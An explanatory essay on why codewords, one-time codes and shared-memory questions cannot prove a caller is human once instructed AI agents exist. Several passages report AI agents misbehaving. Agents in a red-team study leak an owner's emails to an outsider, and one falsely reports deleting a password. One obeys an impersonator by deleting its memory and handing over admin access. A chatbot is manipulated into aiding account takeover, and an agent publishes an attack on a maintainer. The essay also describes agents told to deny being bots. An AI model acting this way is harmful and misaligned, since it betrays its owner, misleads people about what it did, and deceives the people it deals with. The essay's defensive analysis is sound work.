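# Why shared secrets and codewords do not prove that someone is human when AI agents follow instructions

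## What it means to verify that someone is human

Human verification is the attempt to establish, over a phone line or a network, that the other party is a person and not software. Families do it with a codeword agreed on in advance. Websites do it with puzzles, face scans and, more recently, digital credentials certifying that the holder is a real person. AI agents have made the results harder to interpret. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can hold a conversation, operate a browser or place a phone call, and that follows its operator's written instructions. If the operator has given it the codeword, it will produce the codeword. Many other checks have the same weakness because they test for something that usually goes with being human, such as knowing a family fact, solving a visual puzzle or owning a phone, and whoever runs the check must infer from the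 result that the other party is a person.

Alan Turing gave the problem its first well-known form in 1950, when he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An evaluator converses by text alone with an unseen party and tries to decide whether it is a human or a machine. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) begins its survey of humanity checks with this game and its "reverse" form, in which a computer does the judging. The best-known reverse test is the CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for humans and hard for machines. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* describes how it changed from distorted text to an "I'm not a robot" box that quietly scored mouse movements, and then to scoring that users never saw. Sites also asked for phone numbers, which were harder to get than email addresses until virtual numbers arrived. Language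 models now solve many CAPTCHAs and do well at Turing's original game.

### A phone call and a forum

Suppose a father gets a call from someone who sounds like his daughter Anna. She says there has been an accident, the police are holding her, and she needs money within the hour. Click2Houston's *FBI warns of AI voice-cloning scam that mimics loved ones in distress* (2026) describes calls like this, in which criminals clone a voice from a few seconds of audio found online. The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud, for 2025, recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). AARP, the American organisation for older people, says older adults lost $352 million of that. Both totals include fake investment videos and other schemes, so calls that imitate relatives account for only some of the losses.

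Anna's family has a codeword. They took the idea from a December notice in which the FBI (2025) advised families to create a secret word or phrase "to verify their identities". The notice offers the codeword as a way to tell who is calling, but does not claim that it shows whether the caller is human.

A forum may want to admit only humans without learning their names, and some members would leave if asked for them. Digg, a link-sharing site, tried to reopen on roughly these terms and closed again in March 2026, a few months after its public test began. Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'* reports that spammers found the site within hours, and that Digg banned thousands of accounts without bringing the problem under control. In a closing letter quoted by 9to5Mac, Digg's chief executive wrote that bots hit the site so hard "because trust is the product".

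Reddit requires accounts that show signs of automation to pass a check on the user's own device, such as Apple's Face ID or a passkey (a login key that the device stores), according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the aim is to confirm "a person behind the account, not who that person is".

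### Five claims that people run together

The father and the people who run the forum would both say they want to know whether "a real person" is there, but that phrase can refer to any of five claims.

| Claim | What it states | For the father | For the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The other party is a particular person | Is this Anna? | Not needed |
| Humanity | A human is producing these messages | Is a human choosing the words he hears? | Did a human write this post? |
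| Presence | That human is here now | Is she on the line at this moment? | Is someone at the device during the check? |
| Uniqueness | This person has no second account | Hardly matters | Has this member already joined under another name? |
| Authorisation | A person stands behind this act | Does Anna want him to send the money? | Does someone answer for what the account posts? |

Each of these can be true while another is false. A con artist who speaks through a voice filter is human and present but is not Anna. DiResta recounts how an employee of the engineering firm Arup wired about $25.5 million after a video conference in which the firm's finance chief and several colleagues were all deepfakes. Arup would have lost the same amount if living people had been controlling the deepfakes.

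A message can pass an identity check, in the everyday sense of coming from a known contact's account, even if no human wrote it. DiResta describes a group chat in which a member had given an agent access to his WhatsApp account. The messages came from his account with his permission, but software was writing them. Other members noticed the change in style and asked about it, the agent replied that it was a bot, and the moderator removed it.

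A recording of Anna's voice is hers, and a human produced it, but it doesn't show that she is present. She may be asleep in another city when someone plays it. Face ID and Touch ID are much more direct evidence of presence. In Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*, Huffman calls them the most lightweight option because a human has to be there to use them. However, they show presence only at the moment of the check, and a member can pass it and let software post a minute later. Reddit accepts this up to a point, since Huffman has said that people will use AI to write and that the company's concern is whether a live human is behind the account.

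Uniqueness is a separate claim from being human, because one man with ten accounts who types every word himself passes any test of humanity ten times. Siddarth and colleagues call an identity system "unique" if no two people share an identifier and "singular" if no person can get more than one. The forum's worry is the man with ten accounts, so "uniqueness" here means what they call singularity.

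Authorisation is the claim that depends least on having a human at the keyboard. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents, the "A-corp", whose every action carries a cryptographic signature. An outsider can use the signature on a wire transfer to check that the transfer was within someone's authority and trace it to a human principal, without knowing which agent made it or whether it is the same agent as yesterday. A real person can also make a request without authorising it. If a kidnapper makes the real Anna read out a request for money, her identity, humanity and presence are all genuine, but she does not stand behind the request.

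MJ Rathbun is an agent that contributed code to open-source projects. When a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected its contribution to the charting software matplotlib, the agent published a blog post attacking him, and its operator stayed hidden. DiResta calls it "attribution collapse" when nobody can tell whether an agent is acting as a person, on behalf of a person or instead of one.

So the right check depends on what the verifier stands to lose. The father needs to check identity and authorisation. He would still want to help Anna if she had asked an assistant program to ring him because her hands were full, so humanity matters to him mostly as evidence of the other two. The forum needs to check humanity and uniqueness, and has good reason not to check identity. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sorts online deception into compatible categories: "sockpuppets"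 pose as people who do not exist, bot attacks use many accounts to get round a site's rules, and "misleading agents" misrepresent whose goals they serve. A tool that stops one of these may not stop the others.

### How a check works and how attackers get round it

Security engineers call the party doing the checking the verifier and the party being checked the claimant. In the father's case, he is the verifier and the caller is the claimant. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025), which sets the rules for logging in to US government services, defines a claimant as a "subject" whose identity is in question. Its glossary adds that in these guidelines "a subject is a natural person". Secure login therefore assumes that the claimant is human and never tests it. A successful login gives reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the same one who came before.

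The guidelines sort the evidence for this into three factors: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone or hardware key; and something you are, such as a fingerprint or face. A codeword is also something you know. Like a password, it is a shared secret, meaning information that two or more parties hold and outsiders are not supposed to have. The father who trusts Anna's voice is using the third factor, but the guidelines have prohibited biometric comparison based on voice since their 2025 revision.

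The three factors are tied to their owners less firmly than people tend to assume. Temoshok and colleagues state that a determined user can share any authenticator, for example by approving a login prompt for someone else, and that very few technical controls can detect or prevent this. They had sharing with human friends and coworkers in mind, but a user can also give a password or code to a program.

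Using a fixed secret also exposes it, because anyone who overhears the codeword can say it next time. Reusing a recorded answer in this way is called replay. The usual defence is challenge-response, in which the verifier sends a new question or task each time and judges the reply. In the cryptographic version, the verifier sends a random value *c*, and the claimant combines it with the secret *s* to send back *r* = *H*(*c*, *s*). Here *H* is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. The verifier does the same calculation and compares the results. The claimant never sends the secret itself, and an old reply is useless because *c* changes every time. The father can do something similar by asking about last Sunday's dinner, though an impostor could find the answer if someone had posted a photograph of the meal.

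A relay attack defeats even a perfect challenge-response test, because the attacker passes the live challenge to someone who can answer it and returns the answer. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2015) traces the idea to a puzzle the mathematician John Conway described in 1976. A little girl who plays two chess grandmasters by post can copy each one's moves to the other, which guarantees her one win or two draws even if she knows no chess. In 1987 Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio applied this to identification. Adi Shamir had said that one protocol would stay secure even after a million uses in a Mafia-owned shop, and they pointed out that the shop could forward the messages to another shop. Thieves later used the same method against keyless cars. On the father's call, the attacker would find a pretext to text the real Anna the question her father has just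 asked.

A relay attack does not exploit a flaw in the protocol, so better cryptography alone does not prevent it. The standard countermeasure is to time the reply. If the verifier measures a round trip of *t*<sub>m</sub> and the genuine device needs *t*<sub>d</sub> to compute its answer, the device is at most *d* = *c*(*t*<sub>m</sub> − *t*<sub>d</sub>)/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. This works for chips that exchange single bits but not for conversation, because people's thinking time varies. An uncertainty of three seconds in *t*<sub>d</sub> makes the distance uncertain by about 450,000 kilometres, which is more than the distance to the Moon.

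The forum has to worry about a different attack, the Sybil attack, in which one operator poses as many separate participants. The name comes from *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper about networks of computers that share work. Douceur observes that two strangers can prove to a distant third party that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as at most ρ participants, rounded down. This limit holds only if the verifier tests everyone at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can reuse the same resources to pass any number of times. A forum is exposed to this because it admits its members one at a time.

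Douceur concluded that a large system needs a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party. Adler and colleagues propose doing this for people with personhood credentials, which an issuer would grant at most once to each person. AI agents make the need more pressing because an operator who once had to write for ten personas can now run a thousand.

### The instructed agent and what its operator can add

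An instructed agent is an AI agent that follows an attacker's directions, including directions on how to answer checks. The attacker may deploy the agent, choosing the model and writing its instructions, or may take over an honest party's agent by sending it requests that it wrongly obeys. DiResta describes one such takeover, in which scammers asked Meta's AI chatbot for "assistance", the chatbot added their email addresses to other people's accounts, and the scammers then reset the passwords and took the accounts.

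For a verifier, the hijacked agent is often the worse of the two because it may already hold its owner's messages, contacts and open logins, and its actions carry permissions that the owner granted. Login designers faced a similar problem earlier with malware that signs in from the victim's own computer. The remedy, which Temoshok and colleagues describe as authentication intent, is to require the user to do something deliberate, such as press a button. This doesn't work if the button is on a screen the agent controls, because the agent can click it.

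How much a passed check shows depends on what the attacker has given the agent. Instructions are the easiest thing to add. The agent in DiResta's group chat admitted to being a bot because it had no instructions to do otherwise, and one more line could have changed that. Rathbun's operator kept such instructions in a text file, which included the words "You're not a chatbot. You're important." Instructions alone undermine any check that relies on the agent being honest or behaving as it does by default.

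Personal data comes next. For Anna, this means the few seconds of audio, her friends' names, the street she lives on, and the codeword, if someone in the family ever typed it into a chat. Her father's questions then test whether the attacker did the research. The ordering is rough, since a public figure's data takes almost no effort to collect.

Tools extend what the agent can do. A voice cloner turns the agent's text into speech in Anna's voice, a video filter supplies her face, and a browser and an image reader let the agent get through the forum's sign-up page. Any test that relies on something machines do badly has to be redesigned whenever someone releases a tool that does it well.

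The last and most expensive addition is a human helper. Agents already hire people for in-person errands through a service called RentAHuman, and DiResta expects a trade in "mule" accounts, whose verified owners sell or rent out access. A helper can look into the camera, press a finger to the sensor or answer a puzzle that the agent relays. The forum's check is accurate, because a living person passed it, but that person then hands the session back to the agent, which writes everything that follows.

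## What a correct codeword shows

When Anna's father asks for the codeword, he compares what he hears with the word he remembers. If they match, he has learned something about the caller, but not that the caller is human. The argument for this has three premises.

1. The check passes whoever produces the right string, whether that string is a word, a phrase or a row of digits.
2. An AI agent can produce any string that someone has given it.
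3. Anyone who holds the string can give it away, willingly or not.
4. A pass therefore shows that the caller has access to the secret. It does not show that the caller is human.

Codewords can still be useful, and most callers who pass may still be human. If the father could be certain that the three people who know the word had never written it down or shared it with anyone or anything else, a pass would be strong evidence of a human caller. But that certainty would have to come from what he knows about the word's history, which he can't check over the phone.

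### Objections to the premises

When Anna gives the codeword, her father also hears her voice, her breathing and the way she stumbles over the word. One could object to the first premise on these grounds, but listening to the voice is a separate check, and families took up codewords because they could no longer rely on it. The Swiss cybersecurity agency NCSC reports in *Week 31* (2026) that a cloned voice can now hold a conversation in real time. (A later section covers how well listeners detect cloned voices.) A father may also check the codeword less strictly than a website checks a password. The website rejects a password with one wrong letter, but a frightened parent may accept a near miss, or sobbing in place of an answer, so a caller who doesn't have the string can also pass.

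The second premise may seem too strong, because developers train many models to refuse to help with fraud, and models do sometimes refuse. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to trick AI assistants into misbehaving. One assistant refused every fake administrator command a researcher gave it, in more than fourteen variations. But that researcher was a stranger to the assistant, whereas an attacker who deploys an agent can pick a model that refuses less. The codeword instruction also looks innocent, since any daughter setting up her own assistant could write "if he asks for the family word, say marmalade."

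The third premise attracts the most objections, because it seems that a careful family could prevent leaks by guarding the codeword better, changing it often, or replacing it with something that can't leak.

The word is hard to guard because every relative who knows it is a separate risk. Suppose that a family has five members and each has a 4% chance (an invented figure) of letting the word slip in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.96<sup>5</sup>, or about 18%. Each time the word is used, someone could also capture it and reuse it later.

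If the family changes the word often, a stolen word works for less time, but they have to share a new one each time. If they share it in a group chat, an assistant with access to the chat receives it as soon as the relatives do. Frequent changes also make the real Anna more likely to forget the current word.

### One-time codes and keys

The most thorough fix is to replace the word with a code that expires. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026) reports that the blogger Terence Eden proposed this in November 2026. Each relative scans the same QR code, which contains a secret key *K*, into an authenticator app like those used for logging in to websites. The phone then calculates *H*(*K*, *n*) and shortens the result to a six-digit code. Here *H* is a hash function and *n* is the number of 30-second intervals since the start of 1970. This is a form of challenge-response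 in which *n* serves as the challenge. All the phones display the same code because they hold the same key and keep the same time.

On a call, the father asks for the first three digits, and the caller then asks him for the last three. Eden wants each person to check the other because a scammer can say "yes, that's correct" to any number. Splitting the code lets both people use it without waiting for the next code. But with only three digits to guess, a scammer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

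In *Pairwise Authentication of Humans*, the security writer Schneier presents a similar system, in which each pair of people shares its own key, as a way for two humans to "be sure that neither are digital impersonations". That claim is too strong. Rotating codes stop replay, since an overheard code stops working half a minute later, but they do not stop relay or delegation.

In a relay attack, an attacker's agent might call Anna and her father at the same time, speaking to each in the other's voice. The father asks "Anna" for the first three digits. The agent asks the real Anna for them, she reads them off her phone, and the agent repeats them to her father. Anna then asks "her father" for the last three digits, and the agent gets them from the real father in the same way. Father and daughter have now each heard the correct digits, although they have not spoken to each other and the agent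 does not need to know *K*. Passing on three digits takes a few seconds, so a 30-second limit does little to prevent this.

Delegating to an agent is even simpler because the key is a string. Ask Leo!'s *How to Share Two-Factor With Another Person*, written for couples who share an account, explains that two people can scan the same QR code with both phones or keep it in a shared password manager. An agent with the key can calculate the same digits as the phones until the family sets up a new key. Eden concedes that with a stolen or unlocked phone, "You have verified the code, but not the person."

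When a whole family shares one key, a brother can pass as his sister. Giving each pair a separate key at least lets the father learn whose key produced the code. A family of *n* people needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys for this, or 3 for a family of three and 10 for a family of five.

Hardware keys and passkeys keep the secret inside a chip or a protected store and release only the answer to each challenge, so a careless relative has much less to leak. When someone logs in to a website, a passkey also ties its answer to that site's address, so a fake site in the middle gets an answer that the real site will reject. A code that a person reads out or types is not tied to an address, which is why the US login guidelines of Temoshok and colleagues do not count such codes as resistant to phishing. Two phones could in principle run a stronger check during a call and confirm that Anna's phone is at the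 other end, but Anna can still unlock the phone and let an assistant use it.

So stronger technology changes the third premise but doesn't remove it. A holder who can't give away the secret can still let others use it, so "access to the secret" in the conclusion has to include both having the secret and being able to use it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Whether a codeword is good evidence depends mostly on how likely it is to have leaked. A small calculation with invented figures illustrates this.

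Anna's family draws its word at random from a list of 7,776, and the father allows three guesses. A scammer who doesn't have the word therefore passes with probability 3/7,776, or about 0.04%. Of the urgent calls for money in Anna's voice, 10% are scams. The real Anna recalls the word 90% of the time, since she may be hurt or in a panic. Let *s* be the share of scams, *r* the chance that Anna recalls the word and *q* the chance that a scammer passes. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a call is a scam once the caller has passed:

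*P*(scam | pass) = *sq* / (*sq* + (1 − *s*)*r*)

If the scammer has the word with probability *L*, then *q* = *L* + (1 − *L*) × 3/7,776. Suppose scammers make 100 of 1,000 calls and Anna makes the other 900.

| Chance that a scammer has the word | Scam calls that pass | Real calls that pass | Chance that a passing call is a scam | Chance that a failing call is a scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | 810 | 0.005% | 53% |
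| 20% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% | 47% |
| 50% | 50 | 810 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 100% | 100 | 810 | 11% | 0% |

If the codeword has not leaked, a correct answer is very strong evidence against a scam. It lowers the father's estimate of the chance of a scam from 10% to about one in 21,000. If there is a 20% chance that the codeword has leaked, a correct answer still lowers the risk, but the remaining risk is about 500 times as large.

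A caller who fails the codeword is about as likely to be the real Anna as a scammer, because 90 real Annas forget the word and 80 to 100 scammers get it wrong. A father who hangs up for good whenever he hears the wrong word would be hanging up on his daughter in about half of those cases.

In the last row, where every scammer has the word, a pass raises the chance of a scam from 10% to 11%, because Anna sometimes forgets the word and scammers never do.

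A longer phrase does little to reduce these risks. In CBS News' *AI voice scams are on the rise. Here's how to protect yourself*, James Scobey of the password company Keeper Security recommends at least four words. Four random words from the same list give about 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, so nobody will guess them. But when the chance of a leak is 20%, the extra words only reduce the chance that a call that passes the check is a scam from 2.413% to 2.410%.

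Now suppose that no scammer has the word, but Anna has given it to her AI assistant, which makes half of her calls home. Of the 900 real calls, Anna makes 450 and passes 405 times. The assistant makes the other 450 and passes every time. Before the check, an honest caller has a 50% chance of being human. After a pass, the chance is 405/855, or 47%. If Anna remembered the word as reliably as the assistant does, the chance would stay at 50%.

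The same pass still cuts the chance of a scam to about 0.005%. This is why the codeword can serve the father well and would be no use to the forum, which needs to know whether a human is writing. (What Anna has authorised the assistant to ask for is a further question, which belongs with delegation.)

### How the word reaches an agent

The simplest way for a codeword to leak is for someone to share it. One editor quoted in Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* suggested a secret question and answer to the family. A relative immediately blurted out the answer in a group text, so they had to choose a new one. That family noticed the mistake, but a relative who asks an AI assistant to "save our family word in my notes" may not think of it as telling anyone.

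Some people have good reasons to share secrets. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) studied how blind and low-vision Americans get through identity checks for government services, using 219 Reddit posts and interviews with 16 people. They describe offices that make people say their Social Security numbers aloud, and websites that people can't complete without another person's help. Participants saw AI as both a growing source of fraud and a critical aid. For someone who can't read the screen, giving an AI assistant the login details may be the most private option when the alternative is telling a neighbour. Advice never to share a secret with software would therefore burden people who already depend on help the most.

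Callers can also coax the codeword out of the victim. Eva Velasquez, who runs the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, gives CBS News the example of a caller who poses as a grandchild in jail and claims to be too distraught to remember the password, so the grandparent supplies it. Velasquez says her organisation has seen "a couple incidents" in which the victim said the word first. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, another American non-profit, describes the same trick with names. The caller says "It's your grandson", the grandparent asks "Timmy?", and the caller then claims to be Timmy. One-time codes don't prevent this, and Ask Leo!'s *One-Time Code Contradiction* discusses a scam that got people to pass on codes they had just received.

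An agent could also coax the word out of Anna by calling her in her father's voice and asking for it to make sure it is really her. Once she says it, the agent can call her father and use it. A rule that the caller must say the word first would block this, if both of them follow it even when the caller sounds upset.

The rule conflicts slightly with advice from Hany Farid, who studies audio deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, and has a codeword with his wife. He tells Scientific American that couples should quiz each other now and then, because people easily forget a word they rarely use. But a relative's quiz over the phone sounds just like an attempt to steal the word, so families would do better to practise in person.

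An agent may also guess the word from public information. There is solid research on guessing the answers to the security questions that websites used for password resets. *It's No Secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009) tested the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo used at the time, partly by asking participants' acquaintances to guess the answers. Even acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their passwords guessed 17% of the answers correctly, and participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

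Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, studied security questions using data from millions of account recovery attempts at Google. An attacker with a single guess at an English speaker's favourite food would be right 19.7% of the time. Some users had given false answers to make guessing harder, but so many chose the same ones that guessing became easier overall. In addition, 40% of English-speaking American users could not recall their answers when needed. Bonneau and colleagues concluded that it is next to impossible to find questions that are both secure and easy to remember. The guidelines of Temoshok and colleagues do not accept answers to such questions as a login secret.

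A random codeword is hard to guess, but families rarely choose one at random. The American digital-rights group EFF suggests an inside joke or the name of a person or object the family knows well, because the word must come to mind in a panic. Scobey advises against names, towns, streets, phone numbers or anything else a stranger could look up. The research suggests that both have a point, and a private joke that nobody has posted online is probably the best compromise. An agent can now read ten years of a family's public posts in minutes, so a family name is a worse choice than it used to be.

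The recall figures also suggest that the 90% recall rate in the worked example was too optimistic. If Anna recalls the word only 60% of the time, as in the Google data, and the chance of a leak is 20%, then 360 real calls and 80 scam calls would fail. About 18% of the failed calls would be scams, and the rest would come from the real Anna.

The two-call relay works without an earlier leak of the codeword. It is even more damaging against a fixed word than against a rotating code, because the agent hears the word from the real Anna and can use it again next month.

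### Assistants that hold secrets

An assistant that reads its owner's messages has the codeword as soon as anyone types it in a message. An attacker can then try to get the codeword from the assistant, which may be easier to persuade than the family.

Shapira and colleagues gave their assistants email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Each assistant had an owner, but other researchers could also write to it. One outsider pressed an assistant with an urgent story and got a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the outsider. In another test, the researchers hid a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in an owner's ordinary correspondence. The assistant refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when the same person asked for the whole email, it sent everything. It would probably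 also have sent a codeword in the middle of a message about Sunday lunch, where nothing would have marked the codeword as sensitive.

Asking an assistant to forget a secret may not work either. One of the assistants said it had deleted an email containing a password, but it had wiped its own local email setup instead. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's site.

The study's identity-spoofing case concerns how an assistant decides whom to obey. After an assistant called Ash refused several suspicious requests from a researcher, the researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted the name. On the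 researcher's orders, it began preparing to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its name and handed over administrator access.

Ash, the verifier here, accepted a display name, which is weaker proof than a codeword because anyone can type it without having to steal it. The researchers suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID into the assistant's instructions, which should help on Discord but won't work on services without a stable ID. A permanent ID also identifies only an account, so it would not show whether Chris or Chris's own software was giving the orders.

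These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate rates. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The assistants ran on models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The best evidence on how often language models reveal secrets comes from a game described in *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), in which members of the public tried to extract a password that a model had been given. Between October and early November 2024, 15,448 players sent about 280,000 messages. The game randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of chatbot, and the levels got progressively harder. At the hardest level, the model had detailed instructions to protect the password, a filter searched the messages for telltale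 text, and a second model call checked for malicious behaviour. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached that level still got the password, depending on the kind of chatbot.

Those models are now old, and players who reached the last level had already beaten the easier ones, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a family's assistant today. But even a small success rate adds up. If each skilled attacker has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty attackers succeeds. In the researchers' simulation, ending the conversation after three suspicious messages stopped 75% of the attacks that the other defences had missed, but it also cut off more of the legitimate users whose requests looked suspicious. A simpler defence for a family is to keep the word out of any account that an assistant can read.

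### What codewords stop, and how calling back compares

Many official bodies recommend codewords despite this. The FBI recommended them in December 2024 in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* lists similar advice from Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau, Hong Kong's Investor and Financial Education Council and the police of Shizuoka in Japan. Morgan's *The easy ways to outsmart scammers* (2026), written for the British consumer group Which?, lists secret family codes among the habits of the group's own experts. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* also recommends codewords for the workplace and says they can stop AI-assisted scams "in their tracks".

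That promise is reasonable for the most common kind of attack. Chuck Herrin of the security company F5 told CBS News that these scams are "a mass operation" that works through thousands of people and has no special interest in any of them. The caller has a cloned voice and a script, but has not read the family's messages. The worked example's top row is close to the truth for these callers, and the codeword will defeat nearly all of them. It is weaker against someone who has chosen this family and prepared for the call. With AI agents, a mass attack can also be a targeted one, because an operator can have an agent research each of a thousand families for little more than the cost of calling them.

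EFF points out that asking for the word also gives the victim a minute to step back and think, which helps because these scams rely on panic. Even a caller who has the word may fail if the victim has stopped to wonder whether Anna is really in another city.

The FBI, EFF and the experts in CBS News and Scientific American recommend codewords on the basis of judgement and experience, and none of them cites a trial comparing families with and without a codeword. Such a trial would have to measure how often the word leaks, how often relatives forget it, and how often people remember to ask for it. Remembering to ask may be the weakest point. Farid calls codewords "nontrivial to subvert", but only if people have the clarity of mind to ask for them.

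Scientific American tells the story of Jennifer DeStefano, who received a call from people claiming to have kidnapped her 15-year-old daughter and heard what she took to be the girl's voice. In testimony to the US Senate, she said that probably no one has ever stopped a loved one in despair to check who they are. If a parent remembers to ask for the codeword only half the time and 20% of scammers have it, the codeword stops about 40 of every 100 scam calls, however long and random it is.

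The DeStefano scam failed when she learned that her daughter was safe on a ski trip. The main alternative to codewords applies the same principle by having the family hang up and ring the relative on a number they already have. The FBI gives this advice for calls that claim to come from banks and other organisations, and Friends Against Scams, a British awareness campaign, gives it for relatives too. The father has to take the number from his own contacts because, as The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family 'safe word' against AI voice-spoofing scams?* warns, criminals can make a call appear to come from any number they like. It is harder for them to receive calls made to the relative's real number.

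Calling back therefore blocks several attacks that a codeword does not. An overheard or leaked word doesn't help the scammer, because the father doesn't ask for one. The two-call relay also fails, because a new call to Anna's phone doesn't go through the agent. Nobody has to prepare or remember anything, and The Spokesman-Review notes that contacting the relative directly works when someone has forgotten the word.

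Calling Anna back on her usual number can also fail. Friends Against Scams recommends using a different phone if possible, because criminals can sometimes hold the line open after the victim thinks the call has ended. Someone who has stolen Anna's phone, or persuaded her phone company to move her number to another device, will receive the call. Anna may also be unable to answer, and scammers exploit this by saying she has lost her phone and is using a new number. Taiwan's police advise trying the old number anyway, or contacting other relatives.

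The two methods combine well because they fail for different reasons. In the worked example with a 20% chance of a leak, 170 calls fail the codeword check, 80 from scammers and 90 from the real Anna. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the father rings Anna's usual number after each of these calls, that scammers control her number in 1% of their attempts, and that the real Anna picks up 70% of the time. Someone would answer and confirm the emergency about 64 times, and on average less than one of those confirmations would come from a scammer. A confirmation therefore lowers the chance that the father is dealing with a scammer from roughly even to about 1.3%.

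Calling back shows that the other party can answer Anna's phone, whereas a codeword shows that they have access to a secret. Software can do both. If Anna lets her AI assistant take her calls, her father can dial the right number, reach the right phone and hear a program answer honestly in her voice.

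## Shared memories and personal knowledge

If Anna's father has forgotten the codeword, or thinks it may have leaked, he can still ask about something they both remember, such as what the dog ate on the morning of her cousin's wedding. A codeword is the same on every call, but he picks the memory on the spot, and nobody has ever listed all the memories they share. The caller can't know beforehand which one he will ask about.

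In *Access Control by Testing for Shared Knowledge*, Toomim, Zhang and colleagues (2008) proposed that the owner of an online photo album write a question that the intended viewers could answer and others could not, instead of keeping a list of approved accounts. According to the abstract of the group's patent on PatentAlert, these questions hold up fairly well against guessing if the system limits the number of guesses. But people sometimes underestimate how much an attacker can find by searching the web or by trying every plausible answer, of which a question like "What colour was the car?" has about ten.

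Website security questions are closer to codewords. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) describes how the user sets the answers in advance and the site compares later replies with the stored ones. The father stores no answers and asks something new each time, so his check is a form of challenge-response in which the shared past is the secret.

However, Anna's mother, her brother and most of the wedding guests may also know about the dog. A correct answer shows that the caller was there, heard the story or has a record of it, and an agent can have such a record.

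### What changes when an agent can search the messages

Until recently, an outsider would have found few of these memories online. *On Designing A Questionnaire Based Legacy-UI Honeyword Generation Approach For Achieving Flatness* (2017) describes a search of 553 people's Facebook and Twitter pages for answers to ten questions about personal memories. Only 2.71% of them, about 15 people, had revealed any answers, and none had revealed more than two. Language models can do this kind of search on their own, as *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out, but they can find only the memories that someone has posted.

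Private messages contain far more personal knowledge. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages, summarise group chats and draft replies. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reports that the person who installs it must approve the access, but the other people in the conversations don't have to. Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) describes an extension, added in March, that gives Claude similar abilities.

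OpenAI told Sataua that its plugin runs locally by default, builds no index of the messages and reads them only when the user asks for something that requires it. These limits matter for privacy, but they don't help much if an attacker has taken over the assistant and is making the request, or if Anna herself has told it to answer her father. The plugin can also send messages, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* explains that users can approve each one or let them go out automatically. An assistant could therefore look up the dog's breakfast and text the answer from Anna's account.

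The attacker doesn't need access to Anna's computer. Her father's computer holds every message she has sent him, along with his replies. If he has connected an assistant to his messages and an attacker takes it over, the attacker can search much of the shared past that her father draws his questions from.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anna answers 90% of her father's questions correctly and that an agent without the messages guesses 10% correctly. Another agent has the messages, which contain the answers to 80% of the questions, and it guesses 10% of the rest correctly. It gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82% right. If each answer is independent of the others, the chances of getting every question right are as follows.

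| Questions asked | Anna | Agent without the messages | Agent with the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.1% | 55% |
| 10 | 35% | 1 in 10 billion | 14% |

Anna is 729 times as likely to answer all three questions correctly as the agent without the messages, but only 1.3 times as likely as the agent with them. Asking more questions increases the second ratio slowly, and by the tenth question the real Anna has usually got at least one wrong.

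The father would do better to ask about something that nobody wrote down, but families tend to write about the events they remember best. They text about the wedding for months and post the photographs. Nobody mentions which chair wobbled at lunch, but Anna has probably forgotten that too. He needs to ask about a detail that she remembers and nobody recorded, and he has to think of one while someone is telling him that his daughter is in jail.

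Companies that want to ask fresh questions have a similar problem. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes a system that draws questions from a customer's purchase history or personal documents and uses a language model to accept answers that are right in substance but worded differently. Honest customers then don't fail because of a spelling mistake. But because the questions come from records, an agent that can read the customer's email receipts may answer them better than the customer.

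### The Personal Imitation Game

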